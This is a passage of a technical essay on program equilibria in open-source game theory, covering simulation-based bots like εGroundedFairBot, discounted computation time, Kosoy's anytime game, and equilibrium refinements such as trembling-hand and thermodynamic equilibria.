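Mutual cooperation gives each player 3, so player 2 gains from defecting whenever the bracket is positive. For DefectBot, q = 1 and the bracket is 4ε − 2, so DefectBot gains nothing if ε ≤ 1/2. For a program that defects only rarely, q is close to zero and the bracket is close to 3ε − 1, so the program gains if ε is above 1/3. If ε ≤ 1/3, the bracket is negative for every q above zero, and no program gets more than 3. Two copies of εGroundedFairBot therefore form a program equilibrium exactly when 0 < ε ≤ 1/3.

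A program that rarely defects is harder to deter than DefectBot because it loses less when punished. When player 1's program defects, player 2's payoff falls from 5 to 1 if player 2 is also defecting, but only from 3 to 0 if player 2 is cooperating. DefectBot therefore always loses 4 when punished. A program that rarely defects usually loses only 3, because the defection that triggered the punishment happened in a simulation, and in the real game the program is nearly always cooperating.

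| ε | Average runs in a chain | DefectBot's payoff | εGroundedFairBot's payoff against DefectBot | Best payoff available to player 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 20 | 1.20 | 0.95 | 3 |
| 0.20 | 5 | 1.80 | 0.80 | 3 |
| 1/3 | 3 | 2.33 | 0.67 | 3 |
| 0.40 | 2.5 | 2.60 | 0.60 | 3.02, by defecting 1 time in 6 |
| 0.50 | 2 | 3.00 | 0.50 | 3.13, by defecting half the time |

In a 2022 note, Oesterheld gives the limit as ε ≤ 2/3, but for a Prisoner's Dilemma in which the temptation payoff is 4 instead of 5. The same algebra gives his figure, since player 2's payoff becomes 3 + q(3ε − 2), which exceeds 3 only if ε is above 2/3. Punishment now lowers player 2's payoff by exactly 3 in both cases (from 4 to 1, or from 3 to 0), so the limit is the same for DefectBot as for the rare defector. His theorem also allows the players to choose different values of ε, and one may even choose zero, since the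 other player's program is enough to end the chain.

### Three or more players

A program with two opponents would naturally simulate both of them. With ε = 0.1, each program then starts 1.8 simulations on average, each of those starts another 1.8, and the simulations multiply faster than they end. Cooper and colleagues work out how likely such a process is to finish. Let h be the probability that a program halts. It halts if it cooperates outright or if both of its simulations halt, so

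h = ε + (1 − ε)h².

The solutions are h = 1 and h = ε/(1 − ε). When ε is below 1/2, the smaller solution is the probability that the process finishes, so with ε = 0.1 it finishes only one time in nine.

Sometimes a program only needs to simulate one opponent, picked at random, and copy its move. Cooper and colleagues show that this works in a three-player Prisoner's Dilemma in which each cooperator gives every player 1 point and each defector keeps 2, as long as ε ≤ 1/3. Defecting in this game punishes all the other players, so a program doesn't need to know which player defected first.

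This approach fails in games where players have to punish one particular opponent. In one of Cooper and colleagues' examples, players 2 and 3 each choose between giving everyone 3 points and taking 8 for themselves. Player 1 can do nothing, transfer 3 points from player 2 to player 3, or transfer 3 points the other way. If player 1 simulates player 2 and sees it defect, player 1 can't tell whether player 2 is cheating or is punishing player 3 for a defection in player 2's own simulation. If player 1 guesses wrong, it transfers 3 points to the player who cheated.

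Cooper and colleagues solve this by having each program set the depth of its simulations before starting any. Every program receives an endless list of random numbers between 0 and 1 as part of its input, and counts how many come before the first one below ε. If the count is zero, the program plays an opening move. Otherwise it runs every player's program, including its own, on copies of the list with some numbers removed from the front. This gives every simulated program a lower count, so the simulations have to end.

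For example, let ε = 0.1 and let the list begin 0.7, 0.4, 0.03. The count is two. The program first runs every program with the list starting at 0.03, where the count is zero and each plays an opening move. It then runs every program with the list starting at 0.4, where the count is one and each has access to those opening moves. It uses the results of both rounds to choose its own move. A simulated program cannot detect that numbers are missing from the front of its list, so it cannot distinguish the simulation from the real game.

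The programs in effect play a simulated repeated game that ends after each round with probability ε. They can use the full history of that game, whereas εGroundedFairBot can use only one earlier move. They can therefore identify which program defected first, and can use strategies such as grim trigger, which always defects after the first defection.

The programs keep repeating each other's simulations. As a result, if at least two players choose an ε below 1/2, the average running time is infinite, even though the process ends with probability 1. The average can be infinite because the rare long runs are so long. If the programs store the result of each simulation and reuse it, n players need only n different simulations per round, and the average running time becomes finite.

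### What shared random numbers make possible

The outcomes these programs can sustain depend on whether all players receive the same list. If they do, Cooper and colleagues obtain a folk theorem much like Tennenholtz's. For a small enough ε, the programs can sustain any feasible payoffs that give every player more than their threat point, and the players may also coordinate their randomising. These payoffs still include lopsided ones, such as 3.8 for one player and 1.8 for the other in the Prisoner's Dilemma.

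The players also have to agree on how to use shared randomness. If they choose slightly different values of ε, the programs still halt, but their interaction no longer corresponds neatly to a repeated game. The programs also have to treat any use of private random numbers as suspicious, and may have to punish it. Filan found this odd, since a player's private randomness seems to be the player's own business. Oesterheld replied that it depends on the game. If a player can steal one of 20 resources at random, the others may be able to prevent the theft only by predicting the choice.

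Players without a common source of random numbers could create one by each putting a random string in their program. The programs would combine the strings, so that no single player controls the result. But a finite string allows only a finite number of rounds. A program that can detect it is in the last possible round can safely defect, because no other program is simulating it. Cooper and colleagues hope that long strings would make this impractical to exploit, but they leave the question to future work.

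### What simulation cannot sustain without them

When each program has only its own private list of random numbers, it simulates the others using numbers that they will not use in the real game. As a result, two players who both want to punish a third might not do so at the same time.

Cooper and colleagues illustrate this with three pirates who have 30 gold pieces. If all three cooperate, each gets 10. A pirate who defects gets 14 and leaves the cooperators with nothing, but if all three defect, only two succeed. Any pirate can also hire a lawyer. If two pirates hire lawyers, they can force a split of 9 pieces each, but one lawyer cannot stop a defector.

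With a shared list, the other two pirates see the same simulated defection and both hire lawyers, so 10 each is an equilibrium. With private lists, pirate 1 can do better by defecting three quarters of the time. She bases the decision on a random number so far down the list that it stays the same throughout any one pirate's simulations. In those simulations she therefore defects either every time or never, and each of the others catches her at most 3/4 of the time. They catch her independently, so they both hire lawyers at most 9/16 of the time, in which case she gets 9. Otherwise she gets 13 on average (14 when she defects and 10 when she does not), which makes 10.75 overall. If the others responded by defecting instead, she would still get about 10.66.

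Cooper and colleagues prove that with private lists, no programs that use each other's code only by running it can sustain 10 each in this game. Their proof excludes programs that deliberately run forever to punish someone. Tennenholtz's programs can sustain 10 each because they compare the programs' texts, which reveals a different program with certainty. So simulation avoids CliqueBot's brittleness, but in this game it gives up an outcome that CliqueBot's method can sustain.

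Private lists can be a problem with two players as well. Suppose player 1 has $3 and can keep it or send it to player 2. Sending doubles it to $6, and player 2 can then keep everything or return $4. If player 1 sends and player 2 returns the $4, player 1 ends up with $4 and player 2 with $2. Now let player 1 simulate player 2 once and send the money only if the simulated player 2 is fair. If player 2 is greedy with probability q, player 2 expects

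(1 − q)(2 + 4q) = 2 + 2q − 4q²,

which is more than 2 whenever q is between zero and one half. Being greedy a quarter of the time, for example, earns player 2 $2.25.

Cooper and colleagues show that their programs with private lists cannot sustain the fair outcome here, but that a different pair of programs can. Player 2 submits a program that is always fair, and player 1 simulates player 2 twice and sends the money only if both results are fair. Greed with probability q now earns player 2

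(1 − q)²(2 + 4q) = 2 − 6q² + 4q³,

which is less than 2 for any q above zero. Player 1 can safely run two simulations because player 2's program does not simulate anyone. If it simulated player 1 in return, the simulations could multiply as they do with three players.

Private lists are enough when each player's payoff is a sum of separate amounts, one for each player's move. It then makes no difference whether two punishments happen at the same time. For such games, Cooper and colleagues again prove that the programs can sustain any payoffs above the threat points, provided that the players could reach them by randomising independently. This result covers the game in which player 1 transfers points between the other two, where full cooperation is an equilibrium for ε below 1/6. It also covers the Prisoner's Dilemma with a temptation payoff of 4, but not with a payoff of 5, because defecting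 then gains 2 points against a cooperator and only 1 against a defector. Mutual cooperation is still an equilibrium in that game, as the calculation for εGroundedFairBot showed. It is not yet known exactly which payoffs simulation can sustain in other games.

### When one program simulates and the other looks for proofs

Two players may both want to cooperate but choose different methods. Oesterheld's 2022 note shows that their programs can still cooperate, as εGroundedFairBot and DupocBot do. If there is a proof that εGroundedFairBot cooperates, DupocBot cooperates. If DupocBot cooperates, so does εGroundedFairBot, either outright or by copying DupocBot. So if there is a proof that εGroundedFairBot cooperates, it does cooperate, and by Löb's theorem such a proof exists.

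CIMCIC has an easier task because it looks for a proof that its own cooperation implies the opponent's. εGroundedFairBot either cooperates outright or copies its opponent, so its code directly implies that it cooperates if CIMCIC does.

PrudentBot cooperates only with programs that provably defect against DefectBot, so it won't cooperate with εGroundedFairBot, which sometimes cooperates with DefectBot. Oesterheld relaxes the test to require only a proof that the opponent defects against DefectBot with probability at least θ. The two programs then cooperate if θ ≤ 1 − ε. If ε = 0.05, they cooperate when θ = 0.9. When θ = 0.99, PrudentBot defects and gets 1.20 on average, while εGroundedFairBot gets 0.95.

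With this change, any two of the four programs cooperate and form an equilibrium, provided that ε is small enough for the game's payoffs. CliqueBot cooperates with none of them. The note's results assume no limit on proof length, so they apply to a DupocBot that can search indefinitely. εGroundedFairBot would usually have to run a practical DupocBot's whole search, because it determines DupocBot's move by running its code.

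### Should a program cooperate with CooperateBot?

Like FairBot, εGroundedFairBot always cooperates with CooperateBot and so misses the chance to get 5 by defecting. Filan raised this with Oesterheld as a flaw, arguing that most things in the world are not strategic agents and that even in programming tournaments some people submit naive programs that a good entry should exploit.

Oesterheld was less sure that it is a flaw, because an opponent who knows the field may have submitted CooperateBot for a reason. For example, a player could choose at random from a series of programs. The first is CooperateBot, the second cooperates only with programs that cooperate with CooperateBot, and each later one tests how the opponent treats the one before it. A program shown CooperateBot's code then cannot tell whether it is in the real game or in one of these tests, and if it defects, the program running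 the test might not cooperate with it. He also noted that people consider tit for tat a reasonable strategy even though it cooperates with unconditional cooperators.

He accepted that this reply is weak for tournaments, where he guessed that perhaps 30% of entries do nothing useful, and that a program that robustly exploits CooperateBot while cooperating with itself would be desirable. Such a program is hard to write because it would have to test whether its opponent would still cooperate if the program itself defected. The opponent reads the program's actual code, and it is unclear what code to show the opponent to represent "the same program, except that it defects". One could add a rule to defect against any program that never reads its input, but Oesterheld regards such rules as tricks for winning tournaments, not a satisfying solution.

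### An attempt to avoid nested simulation

*A failed solution to open-source game theory* describes an attempt to avoid nested simulations by testing opponents for a general property called niceness. A program is nice if it does not try to exploit an opponent that it believes will cooperate. The proposed program was meant to cooperate with nice programs and defect against all others. It would itself be nice, so such programs should recognise each other and cooperate.

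The simplest test is to run the opponent against CooperateBot and see whether it cooperates. An opponent can cheat by running the program it faces without giving it an opponent. CooperateBot still works, because it ignores its input, but the testing program crashes, because it has nothing to run. The opponent can therefore cooperate with CooperateBot, pass the test, and then defect against the testing program in the real game.

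A more careful version edits the opponent's code, replacing each simulation of the testing program with the answer "cooperate". The testing program then checks whether the edited code can still defect. εGroundedFairBot passes because it now cooperates on both of its branches. The edit also makes the analysis much simpler, since the opponent's code no longer refers back to the program examining it.

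This version still defects against its own copy. The copy examines code and never runs its opponent, so there is no simulation to replace, and the examination cannot establish that the copy will cooperate. Replacing examinations with "cooperate" as well would open a new loophole. An opponent could rewrite the testing program's code so that it always defects, then examine the rewritten code. Replacing that examination too with "cooperate" could hide a branch on which the opponent defects.

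The other problem arises even when the test gives the right answer. The essay's example is BudgetBot, which simulates its opponent for up to one second, then copies the opponent's move if the simulation has finished and defects if it hasn't. BudgetBot passes the test because the edited code contains no slow simulation, so the testing program cooperates. But in the real game, BudgetBot has to simulate the testing program. If this takes longer than a second, BudgetBot defects and gets 5, while the testing program gets 0. BudgetBot can also run out of time against εGroundedFairBot, and according to the essay, the problem affects any program that has to reach a conclusion about its opponent with limited resources.

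## What changes when the programs run against a clock?

BudgetBot sets its own limit of one second. If the rules of the game set the limit instead, the same clock applies to every program, and nobody has to assume that the programs halt. The effect on cooperation depends on the kind of clock. A game can give each program a fixed number of steps. It can let programs run for any length of time, but reduce a player's payoff for every step their program takes. Or it can stop both programs at a random moment and use their current answers as their moves.

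### A fixed number of steps

In *Superrationality in arbitrary games*, Kosoy (2015) has each player submit a string of t bits, which the game runs as a program for t steps with the other players' strings as input. Kosoy calls this the self-modification game because she imagines each player as an agent that rewrites itself before it plays.

CliqueBot still works under the time limit, as long as t is large enough for the comparison. Kosoy's version begins with a text q and cooperates if the opponent's string also begins with q. Players can put anything after q without changing the result, but an extra space inside q still causes defection. Two strings that begin with q are still an equilibrium, as are two DefectBots.

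The limit also does little to reduce the number of equilibria. Kosoy describes a version of CliqueBot that cooperates with probability p when it recognises its own text. Two copies each get 1 + 3p − p² on average, which is 2.25 when p is one half. Any other program would get at most 1 against either copy, so the two copies are also in equilibrium.

Programs that simulate their opponents have more trouble with a fixed limit, because an opponent can hide its move by wasting time. Suppose t is 1,000 and the opponent answers only at step 1,000. A program that simulates this opponent needs some steps for its own work, so it has to answer before the simulation finishes.

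A hard time limit also makes the result depend too much on small differences in speed, as Fortnow and Santhanam point out in *Bounding Rationality by Discounting Time* (2009). In their example, Alice sends Bob a large number and Bob has 100 seconds to find its prime factors. If he needs 101 seconds, he loses everything, although one extra second would hardly matter in real life.

### Payoffs that shrink with computing time

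The computer scientist Lance Fortnow had suggested a gentler rule in a blog post, *Discounted Time* (2008). Economists assume that people value a dollar next year less than a dollar today, and Fortnow applied this idea to computing time. Each step multiplies the value of a result by a number δ slightly below 1, such as 1 − 10⁻¹², so a result that takes t steps keeps a fraction δᵗ of its value. Running for another r steps always reduces the remaining value by the same fraction, however long the program has already run.

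Fortnow (2008), in *Program Equilibria and Discounted Computation Time*, applies this rule to program games. If the programs choose moves a₁ and a₂, and player i's program takes tᵢ steps, player i receives

δ^(tᵢ) · uᵢ(a₁, a₂).

Each player's payoff is discounted only for their own program's computing time. A player whose program never answers gets zero. If the other program answers, its owner gets the best payoff that its move could have earned, discounted. Players can therefore submit any program, including one with loops, which Tennenholtz did not allow. The payoffs cannot be negative, because a player facing a loss would gain by delaying it.

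Discounting does not rescue the program that simply copies its opponent, because two copies never halt and both players get zero. Fortnow's program compares the texts first and simulates only an opponent that it does not recognise:

```
if the opponent's code is the agreed partner program:
    play my part in the agreed outcome
otherwise:
    simulate the opponent's program
    play the move that hurts the opponent most, given its move
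```

If player 2 submits a different program, player 1's program simulates it to predict what it will do, and punishes it. If that program also simulates player 1's program, neither halts and player 2 gets zero.

This punishment can be harsher than in Tennenholtz's theorem, where the punishers choose their strategy without seeing the deviator's move. In matching pennies, one player wins if two coins show the same side and the other wins if they differ. A player can normally win half the time by choosing at random, but programs in Fortnow's model are deterministic, so the simulation reveals the deviator's exact choice and the deviator always loses.

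The players can still coordinate their moves at random by combining random strings they write into their programs. Fortnow uses this to prove a folk theorem for two players. If both players can do better than under the harshest punishment, their programs can come arbitrarily close to any agreed outcome that gives each player at least as much as that punishment, provided that δ is close enough to 1.

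In the Prisoner's Dilemma, if comparing the programs takes t steps, each cooperating player gets 3δᵗ and a deviator gets at most 1. With δ = 1 − 10⁻¹², cooperating is better as long as the comparison takes less than about 1.1 trillion steps.

But an extra space can now do more damage than it did with CliqueBot. If only player 2's file contains one, player 2's program still recognises its partner and cooperates. Player 1's program doesn't recognise player 2's, so it simulates it, finds that it cooperates, and defects, leaving player 2 with nothing. If both files contain an extra space, the programs simulate each other forever and both players get zero, which is worse than mutual defection.

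Even a tiny penalty for computing time can undo an outcome if one player gains nothing from that outcome. In one of Fortnow's examples, player 1 can guarantee a payoff of 1 with a fixed move and can never get more. Reading player 2's code takes time and cannot raise that payoff, so player 1 does better by submitting a program that plays the fixed move at once. An agreement that needs player 1's program to read the code therefore will not hold.

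Discounting also gives sensible results in some games that have no Nash equilibrium. In the Largest Integer game, each player names a whole number. The player with the larger number gets 100, and if they tie, each gets 50. Whatever number one player names, the other can do better by naming a larger one. Fortnow's programs name 1 if they recognise each other, so each player gets almost 50. Otherwise, they simulate the opponent and name a number one higher than its answer. Fortnow and Santhanam study the same game with discounting but without access to the opponent's code. In the equilibrium they describe, both players spend so long writing down huge numbers that their payoffs shrink to zero.

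Fortnow and Santhanam also let the players have different discount rates. Suppose two people are equally patient, and each person's payoff halves after one second. If one person's computer performs a million operations per second and the other's performs a trillion, each operation reduces the payoff of the faster computer's owner by only about a millionth as much. The owner of the faster computer is therefore the more patient player in the game.

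### Known and random deadlines

In Fortnow's model, each program gives a single answer and stops. Suppose instead that the programs can change their answers while they run, and only their final answers count. If both players know the game ends at step 100, a program that watches its opponent's answers can't react to a change at step 100. Each player does best with a program that shows "defect" at that step, so both get 1. CliqueBot is unaffected because it doesn't have to watch the answers.

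The same problem arises in a Prisoner's Dilemma that players repeat exactly 100 times, with a payoff in every round. Nobody can punish a defection in round 100, so both players defect there. Since they will defect in round 100 whatever happens in round 99, they defect in round 99 too, and the same reasoning applies to each earlier round, back to round 1.

With a random deadline, a player who defects knows there may still be time for punishment. In *Recursive Joint Simulation in Games*, Kovarik, Oesterheld and Conitzer (2024) analyse this with a device that simulates both players together. Before the players move, the device shows them a simulation of the same encounter. The simulated players first watch a simulation of their own, and so on. Each time the device is about to start another simulation, there is a small chance, say 1%, that it stops instead. The innermost players then move without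 seeing anything, the players one level up see those moves before making their own, and so on up to the real players. Only the real players' moves earn payoffs, but no player can tell whether it is real.

The innermost simulation corresponds to the first round of a repeated game, and the real encounter corresponds to the last. A player who has watched ten simulations has a 1% chance of being real, as does a player who has watched none. Suppose both players use grim trigger, cooperating until they see a defection. A player who defects gets 5 if it is real. If it is simulated, its defection sets off defection at every level above, including the real one, and it gets at most 1. The expected payoff from defecting is therefore at most 0.01 × 5 + 0.99 × 1 = 1.04, compared with 3 from cooperating.

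If the device always runs exactly three simulations, players who have watched three know that they are in the real game, and they defect. They defect whatever they saw in the simulations, so the game is the same as an ordinary one-shot Prisoner's Dilemma.

A random ending is not enough to sustain cooperation if there is also a known maximum. Suppose the device starts each further simulation with probability 0.8 but never runs more than three. The chances that the real players see zero, one, two or three simulations are then 0.2, 0.16, 0.128 and 0.512. Players who see three know they are real and defect. Players who see two are either real or inside a simulation watched by players who will defect anyway, so they defect too. The same reasoning then applies to players who see one or none, so cooperation fails as it does over 100 rounds. Kovarik and colleagues note that some other games allow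 cooperation even with a fixed number of rounds.

### The anytime game

In 2019, Kosoy proposed a program game with a random deadline. Each program receives the other's code and runs in anytime mode, so it must always have an answer ready. After each step, execution ends with a fixed probability η, and the programs' current answers become their moves in the base game.

| | Fixed limit | Discounted payoffs | Anytime game |
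|---|---|---|---|
| **When a program gives its move** | By step t | Whenever it halts | It always shows an answer, and the one showing at the end counts |
| **Effect of taking longer** | None before step t | The player's own payoff shrinks | Earlier answers are more likely to count |
| **Two programs that simulate each other** | Neither finishes in time | Both players get zero | Both have an answer throughout |

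Discounting is closely related to random stopping, because δᵗ is also the probability that a program is still running after t steps if it stops with probability 1 − δ at each step. Fortnow's rule therefore resembles a random stop where a player whose program hasn't finished gets a payoff of zero. Kosoy's rule instead uses the unfinished program's latest answer.

Number the steps from 0, and let aₖ and bₖ be the two answers showing at step k. The run reaches step k with probability (1 − η)ᵏ and ends there with probability η. Player i's expected payoff is

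η · [ uᵢ(a₀, b₀) + (1 − η) uᵢ(a₁, b₁) + (1 − η)² uᵢ(a₂, b₂) + … ].

This is also the payoff in a repeated game where each round counts 1 − η times as much as the one before. The factor η at the front makes the weights add up to 1. Kovarik and colleagues prove that in repeated games that end at random, scoring the players only on the last round gives the same expected payoffs as discounting all the rounds. With η = 0.01, the average run lasts 100 steps, and an answer at step 100 has about 37% of the weight of an answer at step 0.

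Abram Demski (2018) had already argued, in *In Logical Time, All Games are Iterated Games*, that a single game can work like a repeated one, because an agent can learn about its situation by considering the same game in which both players have had less time to think. Two agents that do this can play tit for tat in a one-shot Prisoner's Dilemma. Demski meant this as an informal aid to intuition and did not want anyone to formalise it. Kosoy's game is one precise version, because a program's answer at an early step is what it would play if it had less time. A commenter on *In Strategic Time, Open-Source Games Are Loopy* conjectures a strong correspondence between the equilibria of repeated games and those of programs that react only to their opponent's predicted output.

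Equal payoffs do not make the anytime game correspond fully to a repeated game. In a repeated game, each player sees the opponent's last move without having to compute it, but in the anytime game a program has to work out its opponent's answers, which takes time on the same clock.

### Copying the opponent's answers

Kosoy describes a program that plays tit for tat in this game:

```
show "cooperate"
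simulate the opponent's program step by step
whenever the simulated program shows an answer, show the same answer
```

The program needs no grounding probability, even though two copies simulate each other without end. Every copy shows "cooperate" from the start, so each program soon has an answer to imitate. Both show "cooperate" for the whole run, and both players get 3.

Kosoy claims that two copies are a Nash equilibrium if η is small enough. She gives no proof, so the test below is an original calculation using the payoffs from the first table.

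Suppose the copying program is always d steps behind. It shows "cooperate" for the first d steps, and then at each step k it shows what the opponent showed at step k − d. With d = 10, the opponent's answer at step 0 affects only the copying program's answer at step 10, so steps 0, 10, 20 and so on form one chain, and steps 1, 11, 21 and so on form another. The run therefore splits into ten interleaved repeated games, and in each of them a round is worth q = (1 − η)¹⁰ times as much as the round before. In general, a lag of d steps gives d games and q = (1 − η)ᵈ.

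Within one of these games, a defection gains the opponent at most 2 immediately (5 instead of 3). In the next round the copying program defects, which costs the opponent 3 if it is cooperating by then (0 instead of 3) and 4 if it is defecting (1 instead of 5). If 3q is at least 2, no defection pays. If 3q is less than 2, the opponent gains by defecting once and then cooperating again. The two copies are therefore in equilibrium exactly when

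(1 − η)ᵈ ≥ 2/3.

With a lag of one step, η can be as high as 1/3, the same limit as for the grounding probability of εGroundedFairBot. The limit falls to about 0.04 with a lag of d = 10 steps and about 0.004 with d = 100. For these longer lags, the average run has to last at least about two and a half times as long as the lag. Kosoy's claim is correct if the lag stays constant, because for any fixed d, some η is small enough.

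### When the copy falls further and further behind

A constant lag is a strong assumption, because a program that runs another program step by step usually needs several steps of its own for each simulated one. If it needs c steps, where c is greater than 1, its lag grows as it runs. With c = 2, a copying program has simulated only the first 50 steps of its opponent by step 100, and only the first 500 by step 1,000.

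An opponent can exploit this by cooperating until some step s and defecting from then on. The copying program finds out only at step cs. Let x = (1 − η)ˢ be the probability that the run lasts until step s. The probability that it lasts until step cs is then xᶜ. The opponent gets 3 if the run ends before step s, 5 if it ends between the two steps, and 1 if it ends later. Compared with always cooperating, it gains

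(T − R)x − (T − P)xᶜ = 2x − 4xᶜ.

For c = 2, this is largest when x = 1/4, where the gain is 0.25. In that case, the run ends before the opponent defects three times out of four. It lasts long enough for the copying program to react only one time in sixteen. The opponent's expected payoff is

0.75 × 3 + 0.1875 × 5 + 0.0625 × 1 = 3.25.

Making η smaller does not help, because the opponent can wait longer. With η = 0.01, the opponent starts to defect at step 138 and the copying program reacts at step 276. With η = 0.001, the two steps are about 1,386 and 2,772. The copying program has more time in the longer run, but its lag has grown in proportion, so the gain is still 0.25.

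The table shows the best time for the opponent to switch, assuming that η is small.

| Steps needed to simulate one step (c) | Probability that the run lasts until the switch | Opponent's gain |
|---|---|---|
| 1.1 | 0.0004 | 0.00007 |
| 1.5 | 0.11 | 0.07 |
| 2 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 3 | 0.41 | 0.54 |
| 10 | 0.72 | 1.29 |

The gain is positive for every c above 1, though it is tiny when the simulation is almost as fast as the original. So if simulation slows the opponent down by a constant factor, two copying programs are not, strictly speaking, an equilibrium for any η.

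A harsher response than tit for tat would not fix this, because the opponent already gets only 1 after the copying program reacts, and no punishment can push that payoff lower. Agreeing to cooperate only up to some step and then defect would not fix it either, because each player would gain by defecting just before that step, when the other program can no longer detect it in time.

Kosoy's claim therefore holds only if the copying program stays within a fixed number of steps of its opponent, however long the run lasts. The rules could guarantee this by moving both programs forward together and showing each one the other's latest answer. A faster computer could also let one player's program keep up with the other's, but only one player can have the faster computer.

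Kovarik and colleagues' device avoids the problem because the players watch the finished simulations before they have to answer, so the time spent simulating does not count. They suggest a trusted third party could run such a device for two donors who each want to give more if the other does. Each donor would submit a program that reads the amounts from the earlier simulations and chooses an amount of up to $100,000. The programs would have no other contact with the outside world, so Kovarik and colleagues are confident that the programs could not tell a simulation from the real decision. They expect it to be much harder to make the two indistinguishable if the programs have direct access to the donors' bank accounts, because the third party would also have to simulate the banks' systems.

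Mutual cooperation is still possible in the anytime game when simulation is slow, if the programs compare texts. CliqueBot can show "defect" until it has finished the comparison, then switch to "cooperate" if the texts match. It never cooperates with a different program, which therefore gets at most 1. Two copies each get 1 if the run ends during the comparison and 3 if it ends later, so they are in equilibrium for every η. If the comparison takes 1,000 steps and η is 0.0001, the run lasts long enough about 90% of the time, and each player gets 2.81 on average. But this version is still brittle in the way CliqueBot was, which the copying program was meant to avoid.

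### Programs with constant memory

Kosoy also suggested restricting the programs to a constant amount of memory, however long they run. Each program can use the other as an oracle, which means it gets the other's output without using its own memory to compute it. She noted that a computer can then run the pair in constant memory too.

A program with constant memory is a finite automaton, a machine with a fixed number of internal states. In the simplest version of Kosoy's game, the program's current state determines the answer it shows, and the next state depends on the current one and the opponent's latest answer. Tit for tat needs two states, one that shows "cooperate" and one that shows "defect", while DefectBot needs only one.

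If one program has m states and the other has n, the pair is always in one of at most mn combinations of states. If the programs use no random numbers, the current combination determines the next. A computer running the game only has to store the current combination. Programs with 8 and 16 states have 128 combinations, so the current one fits in 7 bits. Within 128 steps some combination has to occur again, and from then on the answers repeat in a cycle. The computer can therefore calculate the expected payoffs exactly, even though runs have no maximum length.

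For example, tit for tat and DefectBot have at most two combinations. At step 0 tit for tat shows "cooperate", and at every later step both programs show "defect". DefectBot gets 5η + (1 − η) = 1 + 4η, and tit for tat gets 1 − η. With η = 0.05, these payoffs are 1.20 and 0.95, the same as when DefectBot meets εGroundedFairBot with a grounding probability of 0.05.

The oracle is necessary because a program with m states is too small to fully simulate its own encounter, which can need up to mn states. The oracle also avoids nested simulations, where player 1's program runs player 2's, which runs player 1's again, and each further level needs more memory. With the oracle, the computer keeps one copy of each program and passes the answers between them.

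The restriction makes Kosoy's claim about tit for tat true only if the oracle is fast enough. If each program can read the other's latest answer at every step, the lag is one step and the limit is η ≤ 1/3. If the oracle needs two steps of the clock for every step of the opponent, the lag grows and the late defection is advantageous again. A memory limit alone does not prevent that defection unless the limit is very tight, because the defecting program only has to count to step s, and 20 bits are enough to count to a million.

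Many equilibria remain even among programs with little memory. Kovarik and colleagues describe a player who insists on defecting every tenth time while the other cooperates, and who punishes any refusal. In the anytime game, a program with about a dozen states could do this. When η is small, it would average about 3.2 and its opponent about 2.7, which is still more than the 1 that the opponent would get by refusing. Kosoy hoped to narrow down the equilibria by looking for thermodynamic equilibria among constant-memory programs. In a thermodynamic equilibrium, players usually pick the programs that score best but sometimes pick worse ones.

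## Which of the many equilibria should be chosen?

Two DefectBots are a program equilibrium, and so are two CliqueBots, although the DefectBots earn 1 each and the CliqueBots earn 3 each. Game theorists often narrow down equilibria with a test called a refinement, which assumes that players sometimes pick the wrong strategy and keeps only the equilibria that survive as these mistakes become rare. Two DefectBots seem likely to fail this test. CliqueBot earns as much as DefectBot against a DefectBot, so a player seems to do better with CliqueBot if there is any chance that the opponent has submitted CliqueBot too.

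### Three ways to allow for mistakes

The best-known refinement is Reinhard Selten's trembling-hand perfect equilibrium, from 1975. *The Complexity of Equilibrium Refinements in Potential Games* (Anagnostides, Balcan and colleagues, 2025) defines it using combinations of strategies in which every player gives every strategy some positive probability, but gives at most a small probability κ to any strategy that is not a best response. An equilibrium is trembling-hand perfect if at least one sequence of these combinations approaches it as κ shrinks to zero, however odd the pattern of mistakes in that sequence.

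Roger Myerson's proper equilibrium (1978) restricts how likely mistakes can be relative to one another. A mistake that loses a player more payoff may be at most κ times as likely as one that loses less. As κ shrinks towards zero, the worse mistake becomes infinitely rarer than the lesser one, and *Player-Compatible Learning and Player-Compatible Equilibrium* (2017) points out that this holds however small the difference in payoff.

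Kosoy proposed a third test in 2015. In a thermodynamic equilibrium, player i picks strategy a with probability

μᵢ(a) = exp( uᵢ(a)/τ ) / Σ_b exp( uᵢ(b)/τ ).

Here uᵢ(a) is the expected payoff of a against the other players' probabilities, the sum runs over all of player i's strategies, and τ is the temperature. All players' probabilities must satisfy the formula at the same time. A strategy whose expected payoff is x below the best strategy's is exp(−x/τ) times as likely to be played. At a temperature of 0.1, a strategy that is 1 point worse than the best is about 22,000 times less likely, while one that is 0.1 points worse is still 37% as likely. Players who follow the formula maximise their expected payoff plus τ times the entropy of their choice, a measure of how evenly they spread their probability.

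Economists know the formula as the logit version of quantal response equilibrium. *Quantal response equilibria for normal form games* (McKelvey and Palfrey, 1995) introduced it and fitted it to experiments with human players. *Stochastic Game Theory for Social Science* (Goeree, Holt and Palfrey, 2018) also uses it as a theory of the mistakes people make. Kosoy uses it only to select equilibria, by lowering the temperature towards zero and keeping the limits of the thermodynamic equilibria. Every finite game has at least one such zero-temperature equilibrium, and all of them are Nash equilibria.

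### DefectBot and CliqueBot

Suppose that the players can submit only DefectBot or CliqueBot, and that each submits CliqueBot with probability m. DefectBot earns 1 whatever the opponent submits. CliqueBot earns 3 against a copy of itself and 1 otherwise, which is 1 + 2m on average. The formula then becomes

m = 1 / (1 + exp(−2m/τ)).

Since m cannot be negative, the exponential is at most 1, so m is at least 1/2. Substituting 1/2 for m on the right-hand side shows that m is at least 1/(1 + exp(−1/τ)), which tends to 1 as the temperature falls. The exact solution is 0.66 at a temperature of 2, 0.84 at 1 and 0.98 at 0.5. In the limit, both players submit CliqueBot, so mutual defection is not selected.

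The trembling-hand test gives the same answer here, because CliqueBot is the only best response if the opponent submits CliqueBot with any positive probability. Anagnostides and colleagues give a two-strategy example with the same structure.

The tests come apart when the players have more programs to choose from. Kosoy believes that two DefectBots pass the trembling-hand test in the full program game, because somebody can always construct mistakes that favour them. A single extra program is enough to show how. Call it PatronBot, and let it cooperate only with the exact text of DefectBot. The payoffs to the player who submits the program on the left are then:

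| | against CliqueBot | against DefectBot | against PatronBot |
|---|---|---|---|
| **CliqueBot** | 3 | 1 | 1 |
| **DefectBot** | 1 | 1 | 5 |
| **PatronBot** | 1 | 0 | 1 |

Suppose both players intend to submit DefectBot, but submit each of the other two programs by mistake one time in a thousand. DefectBot then earns 1.004 on average and CliqueBot 1.002, so DefectBot remains the best response. The same holds when the mistakes are rarer, so the equilibrium in which both players submit DefectBot is trembling-hand perfect.

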